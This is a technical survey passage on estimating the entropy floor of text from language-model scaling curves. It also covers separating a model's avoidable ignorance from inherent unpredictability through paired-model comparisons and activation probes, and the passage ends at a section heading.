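Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart in which colour represents the loss, to a precision of about 0.01. Their floor was 1.8172 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.6934 in the original fit. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The two fitted curves are:

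Hoffmann and colleagues: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Besiroglu and colleagues: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original team confirmed that their search had stopped too early. They had averaged the penalty over training runs instead of summing it, and the resulting small numbers met the search program's condition for stopping.

The table shows the losses predicted by both curves for a model of Chinchilla's size and for a smaller model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Losses are in nats per token, and the reducible share is the sum of the size and data terms divided by the total loss.

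| Model | Fit | Floor | Size term | Data term | Total loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 | 33.1% |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 28.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 11.8% |
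| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 7.9% |

In both fits, roughly nine tenths of the large model's loss is irreducible. But the second fit's estimate of the model's ignorance is nearly a third lower, 0.157 nats instead of 0.227, although the total loss differs by less than 3%. For the smaller model, the two curves predict nearly identical losses but divide them differently between ignorance and irreducible loss. A curve can therefore predict losses well without showing how much of each loss is avoidable.

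The standard error of the floor adds to the uncertainty. If we keep the large model's loss at 1.974 nats and move the second estimate of the floor up or down by two standard errors, the reducible share ranges from about 5% to 11%.

### An estimate from recent web text

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published an estimate based on much newer models. They measured the losses of 77 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) and 98 checkpoints of their own character-level models on the same 96 web passages from August 2026 as in the calibration tests. A model that has memorised a passage can have a loss on it below the entropy of text, so they chose long English documents that mentioned a date between June and August. Such documents are less likely to overlap with the training data, though a new page can still contain old quotations.

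Different model families divide text into different tokens, so the researchers measured loss per byte. In English prose, a byte is nearly always one character. Their best estimate of the floor is 0.31727 nats per byte, or about 0.46 bits, with a range of 0.26019 to 0.33373 nats.

With the floor at 0.31727, they fitted each family's reducible loss, meaning the loss above that floor, as a power of model size. The exponent was 0.164 for the character-level models, 0.191 for Pythia, 0.222 for Qwen2.5, 0.247 for Qwen3 and 0.313 for Delphi. For DataDecide models, it was 0.246 when they were trained on the Dolma corpus and 0.253 when they were trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. Doubling a model's size thus removes about 12% of the reducible loss in the Pythia family and 20% in the Delphi family. Part of the difference comes from training data, because the larger Delphi models trained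 on more data, while every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens.

The floor estimate comes from a narrower set of 28 measurements in five public model families. Each measurement is an average over a group of similar models. The researchers assumed that every family approaches the same floor, because all the models predict the same text. They described the loss above the floor with two power laws per family, one for the models' disagreement and one for the error that remains after pooling their predictions. They then tried many values for the floor, and for each value they held the disagreement laws fixed, refitted the other constants, and recorded the squared error.

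The error was lowest with a floor of 0.31727. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated every floor between 0.26019 and 0.35190 as plausible, because each gave an error within about 26% of the minimum. They then lowered the top of the range to 0.33373, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a recent open model, had already achieved that loss on the passages. The 26% margin comes from a standard formula for a 95% interval, but the formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors, so they call the result a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval.

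The reducible part of each model's loss is its measured loss minus the floor. The Pythia and Delphi rows use the average loss of several training runs.

| Model | Loss, nats per byte | Share if floor is 0.260 | Share if floor is 0.317 | Share if floor is 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 72% | 65% | 64% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 42% | 29% | 25% |
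| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.395 | 34% | 20% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 22% | 5% | 0% |

The choice of floor hardly matters for the smallest model, because most of its loss is avoidable at any plausible floor. For the best model, the estimated share of loss due to ignorance ranges from zero to more than a fifth. It reaches zero only because the upper limit for the floor is that model's own loss, and the model probably has more to learn. Loss curves are therefore more useful for measuring the ignorance of small models than of the strongest ones.

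Another difficulty is that some of the loss the fit counts as irreducible may come from too little training. The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the floor formula has no separate term for data. Even an infinitely large model would have some excess loss after so few tokens. The curve by Besiroglu and colleagues puts that excess at 0.13 nats per token, or about 0.03 nats per byte at Pythia's average of 4.7 bytes per token. This figure is rough because it comes from other models and other text, but it is nearly twice the gap between the best estimate of the floor and the top of its range.

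### Estimates for other texts

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the procedure on C4, which dates from 2019, and estimated a floor of 0.38504 nats per byte, with a range of 0.31973 to 0.41740. In another comparison they used an earlier C4 floor of 0.4365, but DeepSeek-V3-Base (0.4304) and GLM-4.5-Base (0.4174) both have lower losses on the same passages. Either the earlier floor was too high or the models had memorised some of the text, which is possible because the pages have been public for years.

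Other researchers have estimated the entropy of text without extrapolating to larger models. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average language-model loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to the top of Shannon's range. This is an upper bound on the entropy, since the loss includes the model's ignorance. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reduces books from Project Gutenberg to 26 letters and spaces, and estimates 0.77 bits per character from the frequencies of character sequences, without a language model.

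| Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English, Shannon | People guess the next letter | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| English text, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | Loss of a language model | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Gutenberg books, *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Frequencies of character sequences | 0.77 |
| Educational web pages, context of up to 512 bytes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Extrapolated floor | 0.59 |
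| C4 web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Extrapolated floor | 0.56 |
| August 2026 web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Extrapolated floor | 0.46 |

The extrapolated floors are lower than the other estimates, as we would expect if they exclude the predictor's ignorance. But the floors differ from one another by more than a quarter, so there is no single entropy of English to subtract from every model's loss. A floor has to come from the same kind of text as the loss, and from models that saw a similar amount of context.

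Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 800. If both models assign the same probability to the whole passage, the second has a 25% higher loss per token, even though it predicts the passage equally well. A floor in nats per token, like those from the Chinchilla experiments, therefore applies only to models with the same tokenizer.

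### The shape of the curve

No experiment has reached the floor, so its estimated value depends on the formula chosen. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two formulas on models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the more flexible Farseer formula gave one near zero. The paper supports the second result by pointing out that a long enough passage usually occurs only once in a corpus, so it has only one recorded continuation and the entropy is zero. But this is the entropy of the record, and the writer could have continued differently. The disagreement between the formulas is harder to dismiss, because it shows that whether researchers find a floor at all can depend on the curve they fit.

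*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports an unexpected floor in its loss curves. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a language model's internal activations from a small set of features. A large enough one could reconstruct them perfectly, so the error was initially expected to fall to zero, but the curves fitted much better with a floor. The paper's tentative explanation is that activations contain some parts with little structure, on which the error falls very slowly. On pure random noise, ten times as many features would reduce the error by only about 9%, compared with 45% on activations from the language model GPT-2 small.

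The same could happen with text. If models learn common patterns quickly and rare facts very slowly, the total loss will appear to level off while the models still don't know many of the facts. The fitted E would then include loss from facts that a much larger model could learn, so researchers would mistake ignorance for unpredictability.

E could also be too high because all the models share a limitation. Transformers of any size may be unable to do some long calculations in a single step, such as finding a distant digit of π, and the curve would then approach the lowest loss that transformers can reach instead of the entropy. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits curves with a common floor to two designs for models that process images and text. It calls this floor a structural assumption, and the floor can be interpreted as entropy only if the architectural error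 of both designs vanishes as they grow. The paper also warns that fitted floors are sensitive to which training runs the fit includes.

### Longer contexts lower the floor

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that, on average, more context never increases the entropy of the next token. A model's training loss is averaged over every position in its context window, including the first few, which have almost no text before them. The lowest loss it can reach is the average entropy over those positions, so a longer window lowers this minimum.

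Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the effect by giving four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters more and more of a text and recording their loss on the next token. On C4, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, although Shannon had placed the plateau at about 100. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. They also counted pairs of characters, without using a model, and found weak statistical links between characters thousands of positions apart, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of the models.

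Poems had a higher loss than web pages and did seem to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether this was a property of poetry or a result of the models' training data.

Lufkin and colleagues measured how much each doubling of the context reduces the loss, using Qwen and Llama base models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They found gains at every length they tested. The gain from extending the context from C to 2C follows a power law:

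h(C) − h(2C) = (1 − 2^−η) · K · C^−η

Here h(C) is the loss with a context of length C, and K and η are positive constants. If η were 0.5, each doubling would bring about 71% of the gain of the one before, and all future doublings together would bring 3.4 times the gain of the next one. The loss would therefore approach a limit, but the formula can't determine that limit because it contains only differences between losses, in which the limit cancels. The same gains are consistent with a final entropy of zero or of half a bit. The unknown limit matters little for a model with a fixed context window, because the relevant aleatoric uncertainty is what remains with that window.

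### An average over all tokens

Even if we knew the floor exactly, it would give only a model's average ignorance over a large body of text. On the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter model has an average excess loss of 0.157 nats per token. This loss could be spread evenly, with every prediction slightly wrong, or it could come entirely from one token in twenty, if each of those tokens had a single correct answer and the model gave it a probability of about 4%. The model would often fabricate facts in the second case but rarely in the first, although its average loss could be the same.

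Loss varies widely from token to token, so subtracting the same floor from every token's loss would make no sense. Scheibner and colleagues found that, as the context grows, models predict an increasing fraction of tokens with near certainty, while remaining quite uncertain about many others. The average floor is far too high for a token that follows inevitably from the context, since its entropy is near zero, and far too low for a token at the start of a new paragraph.

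## Paired models: using a larger model's confidence to label a smaller model's uncertainty

A loss floor gives only a model's average ignorance, but comparing two models on the same text gives an estimate for each token. If a small model spreads its probability over many next words and a much better model is nearly certain of one, the small model's uncertainty was probably avoidable. If the better model is just as uncertain, the text may be unpredictable at that point.

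Ahdritz and colleagues (ICML 2024) used this comparison to label tokens. They call a token epistemic-like if the small model is uncertain about it and the large model is confident, and aleatoric-like if both are uncertain. They add "-like" because the large model only approximates the true distribution.

### The labelling procedure

In the main experiments, the small model was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and the large model was LLaMA 30B or 65B. Ahdritz and colleagues also paired Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 70B, and Pythia 1.4B with Pythia 12B. Models in the same family share an architecture, training data and a vocabulary, and the shared vocabulary makes their predictions easy to compare token by token.

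The labelling has four steps:

1. Run both models on every text and compute the entropy of each model's prediction at every token.
2. Keep only the tokens at which the small model's entropy is at least 2 bits and less than 3.
3. Label a token epistemic-like if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric-like if it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Discard the rest.
4. Group the remaining tokens by the token that comes just before them. In each group, discard random tokens from the more common class until the two classes are about equal.

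Suppose the small model's entropy on a token is 2.4 bits. The procedure labels the token epistemic-like if the large model's entropy is 0.1 bits, labels it aleatoric-like if that entropy is 2.45 bits, and discards it if that entropy is 1.3 bits.

Most of the text came from 71,586 Wikipedia articles, about 18.5 million tokens, created between the end of the models' training data and June 2023. The creation date matters because an older article could have been in the training data even if it was edited recently. The researchers set aside 2,900 articles for validation and 2,900 for testing. They also used the evaluation and test sets of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, and looked separately at its computer code, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and European Parliament proceedings.

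### What the filters prevent

The labels were for training a probe to predict them from the small model's activations. Each filter rules out a way the probe could succeed without detecting ignorance.

The two models' entropies rise and fall together, so without the entropy band a probe could guess the large model's uncertainty from the small model's. Within the band, this correlation nearly disappears for the LLaMA pairs. The best rule based only on the small model's entropy labelled 54% or 55% of their tokens correctly, where random guessing would give 50%. For the Pythia pair it reached 59%, so the band worked less well there.

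Balancing by the preceding token prevents a cruder shortcut, in which the probe predicts the label from that token alone. Both models are usually uncertain after a full stop, since the next sentence could begin in many ways, so a probe could learn to label every token that follows a full stop "aleatoric-like". If "the" comes before 900 aleatoric-like tokens and 100 epistemic-like ones, the fourth step keeps about 100 of each. As a check, the researchers trained a classifier on the preceding token alone, and it was right only 55% of the time.

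The gap between the two classes removes borderline tokens, which makes the labels cleaner but the task easier. In a second version without the gap, the researchers split the tokens at a large-model entropy of 1 bit, and also tried 0.5 and 0.2 bits.

These filters make the labelled data unlike ordinary text. Within the band, the large model's entropy is usually close to the small model's and only rarely near zero, so epistemic-like tokens are much less common than in the balanced data. Counting the labels therefore can't show what share of a model's uncertainty is ignorance.

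### The Oppenheimer passage

To illustrate the method, Ahdritz and colleagues coloured a passage from Wikipedia's article on J. Robert Oppenheimer according to the difference in entropy between LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 30B. Where the difference was more than 2 bits, they also printed the small model's top three guesses.

Many of these tokens are part of factual statements. Where the passage names Max Born as Oppenheimer's doctoral supervisor, the small model guessed "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert" for the first name. Where it later mentions the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, the small model guessed "quantum", "theory" and "electron" instead of "Born".

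Other tokens look less like missing knowledge. One is the second "to" in the passage's closing explanation that the approximation allows nuclear motion "to be neglected to simplify calculations". The small model's guesses were "in", a full stop and "and", any of which could sensibly come next. Another is the first part of "questioning" in the passage's quotation from the examiner James Franck, who said that Oppenheimer "was on the point of questioning me". The small model's guesses were "saying", "asking" and "being". The researchers remark that the large model seems familiar with the quotation.

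That familiarity may come from the article itself, because the Wikipedia article on Oppenheimer is old and LLaMA's training data included older Wikipedia text. Whether it counts as knowledge depends on how often other people repeat the remark. If many writers quote Franck, the true distribution after his opening words is concentrated on what he said. But a model that confidently completed the sentence would only be reproducing its training data if just one article had contained it.

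### Comparing two distributions

Let s be the small model's distribution and r the large model's, with r serving as the reference. The labelling procedure uses the entropy of r, and the colouring uses H(s) − H(r). Another candidate is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m = (s + r)/2:

JSD = ½ D(s‖m) + ½ D(r‖m)

Ahdritz and colleagues tried the large model's entropy, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the logarithms of both as targets for their probes. They kept the plain entropy because their probes could reach high accuracy with it. But a target that a probe can predict accurately may still be a poor measure of ignorance.

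Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the KL divergence D(r‖s) instead. If r were the true distribution, this would be exactly the small model's excess risk.

The table compares these measures in five invented cases. All values are in bits.

| Small model's prediction | Large model's prediction | Label | H(r) | H(s) − H(r) | JSD | D(r‖s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words, 0.25 each | One of them, 1 | Epistemic-like | 0 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
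| Four words, 0.25 each | The same | Aleatoric-like | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four words, 0.25 each | Two of them, 0.5 each | Discarded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Four words, 0.24 each; four others, 0.01 each | The reverse | Aleatoric-like | 2.24 | 0 | 0.76 | 4.22 |
| Norway 0.99, Sweden 0.01 | Sweden 1 | Outside the band | 0 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 6.64 |

In the fourth case, the models favour entirely different words, but their predictions are equally spread out. The entropies match, so the procedure labels the token aleatoric-like, even though the small model would lose more than 4 bits if the large model were right. In the fifth case, the small model is confidently wrong, and the entropies again differ very little.

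The two divergences detect both problems, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 1 bit and treats the two models symmetrically, so it doesn't measure how much loss the small model could avoid. The KL divergence measures this if the large model is right.

### The difference in loss on real text

A researcher can also let the token that actually came next decide between the models. If that token is y, the small model's loss minus the large model's loss is:

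−log₂ s(y) + log₂ r(y) = log₂ (r(y) / s(y))

To find the expected value of this difference, we average over tokens drawn from the true distribution p. Each model's expected loss is the entropy of p plus the model's divergence from p:

expected difference = [H(p) + D(p‖s)] − [H(p) + D(p‖r)]

expected difference = D(p‖s) − D(p‖r)

The unknown entropy H(p) cancels, so there is no need to estimate it. The difference is the small model's ignorance minus the large model's, so it understates the small model's ignorance by exactly the large model's ignorance.

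Suppose every writer completes the sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in __" with "Sweden". If the small model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.4 and the large model gives it 0.8, their losses are 1.32 and 0.32 bits. The difference of 1 bit understates the small model's excess risk, which is 1.32 bits. If the large model also gave "Sweden" 0.4, the difference would be zero and the comparison would detect none of the small model's ignorance.

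The formula holds only on average, so the difference in loss on a single token can be misleading. Suppose two endings are equally common, the small model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The small model's loss is 0.58 bits lower than the large model's when the first ending occurs and 2 bits higher when the second does. The average difference is 0.71 bits, which is the small model's ignorance of 0.74 bits minus the large model's 0.03. Since ordinary text supplies only one continuation per context, a researcher would need to average over many similar tokens to get a reliable figure.

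The KL divergence D(r‖s) is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which token came next, but it requires more trust in the reference. Suppose the two endings are equally common, the small model correctly gives each 0.5, and the large model is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.53 bits, which would be counted as ignorance even though the small model's probabilities are correct. The average difference in loss is −0.74 bits, which correctly shows that the large model is worse.

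If both models are calibrated, the entropy difference used to colour the Oppenheimer passage equals the loss difference on average, because a calibrated model's average entropy equals its average loss. The average entropy difference therefore understates the small model's ignorance by as much as the average loss difference does.

### Choosing what to train on

To train models more efficiently, researchers use the same difference to choose training data. Many of the examples with the highest loss are noise, such as mislabeled images, from which the model can learn nothing useful. Subtracting a reference model's loss from the model's own loss lowers the priority of examples that are hard for both.

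Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) proposed a score called the reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS, in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. They first train a reference model on held-out data. Then, as the main model trains, they repeatedly compute its loss on each example in a batch of candidates, subtract the reference model's loss, and train on the examples with the largest difference.

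Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single tokens in *Rho-1*. Their reference model was trained on carefully selected text. The main model still processes whole documents, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss contribute to its training. Evans and colleagues used the difference in loss to choose whole batches of images and captions in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024).

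The reference model in these methods doesn't have to be larger than the main model. It can be better because of its training data. The methods also tolerate errors that would matter more when measuring uncertainty. If the reference hasn't learned a fact either, the main model may miss a chance to learn it, but training can still be faster overall. So even a large gain in training speed would not show that the score is right about any particular token.

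### How much the reference matters

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a separate reference model for each family. For Pythia they used MPT-30B, which had a lower loss than two other candidates on 16 trial passages, and they left those passages out of the scoring. They used Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen and a 25-billion-parameter Delphi model for Delphi. For DataDecide they used OLMo-7B and left out the largest DataDecide size, because they were less sure of the reference's quality when the models being measured came close to it.

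They note that the size of the estimates depends on the reference. The table gives an idea of how much, using losses they measured on web passages from August 2026. It subtracts the loss of each of three possible references, and then their best estimate of the loss floor, from the losses of three smaller models, in nats per byte.

| Smaller model | Minus Qwen2.5-72B | Minus DeepSeek-V3-Base | Minus DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Minus estimated floor |
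|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.519 | 0.549 | 0.581 | 0.597 |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.271 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0.129 |

Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base as the reference raises the estimated ignorance of the smallest model by 12% but more than doubles the estimate for the largest. A reference is most useful when it is far better than the model being measured. The estimate may miss most of the ignorance of a model close to the frontier, because no available reference is much better.

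At least 0.06 nats per byte of Qwen2.5-72B's own loss is also avoidable, assuming that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had not seen the passages. This is more than the gap in loss between Qwen2.5-72B and the Delphi model.

Using the strongest model available is not always practical, because computing a KL divergence requires both models to assign probabilities to the same set of tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore had to align the vocabulary of each model family with that of its reference. Average loss per byte avoids this problem but doesn't give a full comparison at each token.

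### Where the labels go wrong

Ahdritz and colleagues describe the aleatoric-like class as a catch-all that includes both unpredictable text and tokens about which both models are ignorant. For example, one of the new Wikipedia articles gives the population of a sub-district in Yemen as 2,623 in the 2004 census. The census determines the number, so a model that is unsure of the digits lacks knowledge. But if the large model hasn't learned the number either, the procedure puts the digits in the same class as a free choice of words.

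The choice of text probably makes this more common. Articles written after the models' training ended tend to cover obscure subjects or recent events, which even the large model is likely to know little about. Older articles would contain more familiar facts, but the large model might have memorised the articles.

Memorisation causes the opposite error. If the large model has memorised an article containing "Sweden has beautiful lakes", it may give "lakes" a probability near 1, although other writers would have chosen other words. The method then labels the small model's reasonable uncertainty as epistemic-like. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from real ignorance, and that the small model can't predict which passages the large one has memorised. The derivation of the loss difference also fails here, because it assumes that the observed token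 is a new draw from p, not one the large model was trained on.

Uncertainty about many tokens comes from both ignorance and unpredictability, and a label with two values can't show how much comes from each. The gap excludes most of these tokens from the data, but they still occur in real text. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the problem is smaller than it seems, because an uncertain claim can often be traced to a single token. In the Oppenheimer passage, for example, the choice between "Max" and "Arnold" largely determines which supervisor the model names. But the method treats each token separately, so it can't detect when two different wordings make the same claim.

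The entropy band excludes some of the most harmful mistakes, such as the confident Norway prediction in the table, which never receives a label. Even the less confident prediction of Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2 has an entropy of 1.52 bits, which is below the default band. The researchers also tested bands from 1 to 2 bits and from 3 to 4 bits, but for confident errors they rely on calibration, which keeps the proportion of such errors low. Such errors could still be numerous in a long text where the model is confident about most words.

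Chat models make poor references because post-training often leaves them overconfident, and an overconfident reference would cause unpredictable tokens to be labeled epistemic-like. Ahdritz and colleagues used a chat version of Llama 2 7B in one experiment, but as the small model. Overconfidence in the small model affects which tokens fall in the band, since a chat model that is overconfident about a fact may no longer register as uncertain.

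The strongest models often can't be used as the larger model, because companies that offer a model only as an online service usually reveal the probabilities of just a few top tokens, or none. Computing the entropy requires the whole distribution. The loss difference requires only the probability of the token that occurred, but the service may not report that token if the model gave it a low probability.

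### Would a larger reference solve the problem?

Ahdritz and colleagues reply that scaling up the large model would address the errors caused by its ignorance, and they suggest a GPT-4-level model as a better reference than LLaMA 65B. A larger model has learned more facts, so fewer knowable facts would be labeled aleatoric-like.

Ahdritz and colleagues found that probes did about equally well with labels from LLaMA 30B and from the larger LLaMA 65B. Probes trained on the 30B labels and tested on the 65B labels reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for probes trained on the 65B labels. The AUC here is the chance that a probe ranks a random epistemic-like token above a random aleatoric-like one. They suggest that the 30B model may already contain enough knowledge to provide useful labels.

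Another explanation is that the two large models are ignorant of the same things. They come from one family and share training data, so neither could learn a fact missing from that data, whatever its size. A larger model from the same family can therefore reveal only what the small one failed to retain or work out from the shared data. A reference model trained on more or different data would be a better test.

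Ahdritz and colleagues also give reasons why a larger reference model might make the labels harder to predict. Larger models recognise subtler regularities, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms, which a human reader might take for free choices. The small model's uncertainty in these cases is avoidable, so the new labels are correct, but its activations may contain little sign of this. Larger models may also have memorised more text, which adds wrong labels. The researchers leave open whether greater scale and the right data would be enough. As an alternative, they suggest first applying their prompting method to the large model to find the tokens on which it is itself ignorant.

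### An attempt to build true labels

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to create labels without a large model. They used Wikidata, a database of facts associated with Wikipedia, and chose relations in which many items share one answer, such as books and their authors or places and their countries. They wrote prompts for each relation in both directions. A forward prompt, such as "Stockholm is a place in the country __", has one correct answer, so uncertainty about it should be epistemic. A backward prompt, such as "Sweden is home to __", has many correct answers, so uncertainty should be aleatoric. They kept only backward prompts with at least five answers in Wikidata.

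The attempt failed. The researchers could not write a diverse enough set of prompts, and the models often did not respond to them as expected. Wikidata's categories are so broad that it was hard to write prompts that sounded natural in both directions. The researchers thought it might help to use narrower categories, write better prompts, have language models write the prompts, or remove questions that a large model gets wrong.

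Even with better prompts, the number of correct answers would not fully determine the kind of uncertainty. Another forward prompt was "Stockholm is located in __", which a writer could continue with "Sweden", "eastern Sweden" or "the province of Uppland", so a model that knows the country could still be uncertain about the next token. On a backward prompt, a model that has never learned what a particular author wrote will also spread its probability over many titles, but this uncertainty comes from ignorance. The 539 matched questions that Goloburda and colleagues wrote in 2026 partly avoid the wording problem because they ask for short answers, but a model can still be ignorant of the answers to a question that has several.

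## Probe experiments: predicting the larger model's confidence from the smaller model's activations

Labelling a token in this way requires running both models, so it doesn't help someone who can run only the small one. But a researcher can run the large model once over a sample of text and train a probe to predict the large model's confidence from the small model's activations, the lists of numbers the small model computes on the way to its prediction. If the probe also works on new text, it can flag the small model's ignorance without the large model.

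### Training one model to predict another's errors

The same idea appears in DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, in which Lahlou and colleagues train a second model, the error predictor, to predict the main model's loss. Subtracting an estimate of the irreducible part gives the estimate of ignorance:

estimated ignorance at x = predicted loss at x − estimated irreducible loss at x

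If the forecaster predicts 18 degrees, and temperatures recorded after similar maps average 15 with a variance of 4, an error predictor trained on her record would learn to expect a squared error of about 13. Subtracting the variance gives 9 as the estimate of her ignorance.

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the method with the Gaussian process whose error bars missed the true curve in the gap between its data points. The error predictor learned to convert the process's variances into its actual squared errors. The resulting estimates were more reasonable and would have directed a researcher to the gap. The demonstration uses a single curve, with held-out points for measuring the errors, so it shows how the correction works but not how accurate it would be on a harder problem.

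If the main model is still learning, its recorded losses go out of date, because training on a point usually lowers the model's error there. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor additional inputs, mainly the density of the training data around x and the main model's own variance. A frozen language model's losses don't go out of date, but they must still come from text it was not trained on, because memorised passages would make it look better informed than it is.

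For question answering, researchers often don't need to subtract the irreducible uncertainty. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The predictions remained accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, and confidence tended to rise when the prompt contained relevant hints. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that each question in such work has one known answer, so the uncertainty is effectively always epistemic. A passage of ordinary text may have many plausible continuations, but researchers see only one of them, which makes the irreducible uncertainty hard to estimate.

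The probes of Ahdritz and colleagues can be understood as a solution to this problem. If the small model is calibrated, its entropy estimates its loss, so the first term needs no error predictor. The large model's entropy stands in for the second term, and the probe learns to predict it. For example, if the small model's entropy is 2.4 bits and the probe predicts 0.3 bits for the large model, the estimated ignorance is 2.1 bits. Within an entropy band of 2 to 3 bits, the first term hardly varies, so differences in estimated ignorance come almost entirely from the probe's predictions.

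### Inputs and training

Each layer of a language model replaces the list of numbers at every token with a new list that draws on more of the context, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's list. Ahdritz and colleagues gave their probes the list at the position from which the small model predicts the token in question. They took this list from either the final layer or the middle of the network, which is layer 16 of 32 in LLaMA 7B and layer 8 in Pythia 1.4B.

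Call this list a. A linear probe multiplies each number in a by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

P(epistemic-like) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

The researchers also trained nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of 2,048 units between the activations and the output. They kept the language model frozen and trained both kinds of probe to minimise cross-entropy on the labels, with a learning rate of 0.00001, until the loss on the validation articles no longer improved.

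A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in a simple form. A nonlinear probe might compute some of that information itself. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, the AUC of the nonlinear probes varied by only 0.002, so chance had little effect on the results.

### The baselines

A probe is only interesting if it does better than simpler predictors, and Ahdritz and colleagues compared theirs with three:

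- The best entropy threshold (BET) labels a token epistemic-like or aleatoric-like according to whether the small model's entropy is above or below a cutoff. The researchers chose whichever cutoff worked best.
- The best entropy threshold after fine-tuning (BET-FT) does the same after some extra training. The researchers trained the small model's output layer, which turns the final activations into token probabilities, to imitate the large model on the new text.
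- Prediction from initial embeddings (PIE) trains a probe on the small model's representation of the preceding token alone, before any layer has combined it with the rest of the context.

BET-FT controls for a difference in training between the probe and BET. The probe trains on new articles and on labels derived from the large model, while BET uses the small model's original entropy, without this extra training. If the extra training explained the probe's success, BET-FT, which retrains the output layer, should do about as well.

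The table gives the AUC on balanced Wikipedia data for tokens in the 2-to-3-bit band, with the gap between the classes. The probes in the LLaMA and Pythia rows use a middle layer, and those in the Llama 2 row use the final layer.

| Small and large model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | BET | BET-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
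| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | – |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

PIE reached an AUC of only 0.54 on the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair, the same as BET. Fine-tuning the output layer (BET-FT) helps, especially for Pythia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the Pythia probe beats guessing by 0.37 and BET-FT beats it by 0.25, about two thirds as much. For LLaMA 7B and 65B, BET-FT's gain over guessing is just over a third of the probe's. The LLaMA result is therefore much stronger evidence that the activations contain something that entropy leaves out.

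The results were similar in other entropy bands. Linear probes on the final layer of LLaMA 7B, trained and tested on the Pile, had an AUC of 0.90 for the band from 1 to 2 bits and 0.93 for the bands from 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 bits. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, predictions from the model's entropy were no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.49. A linear probe reached 0.90, the same as for the base model, so chat training evidently preserved the information the probe uses.

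### From Wikipedia to other text

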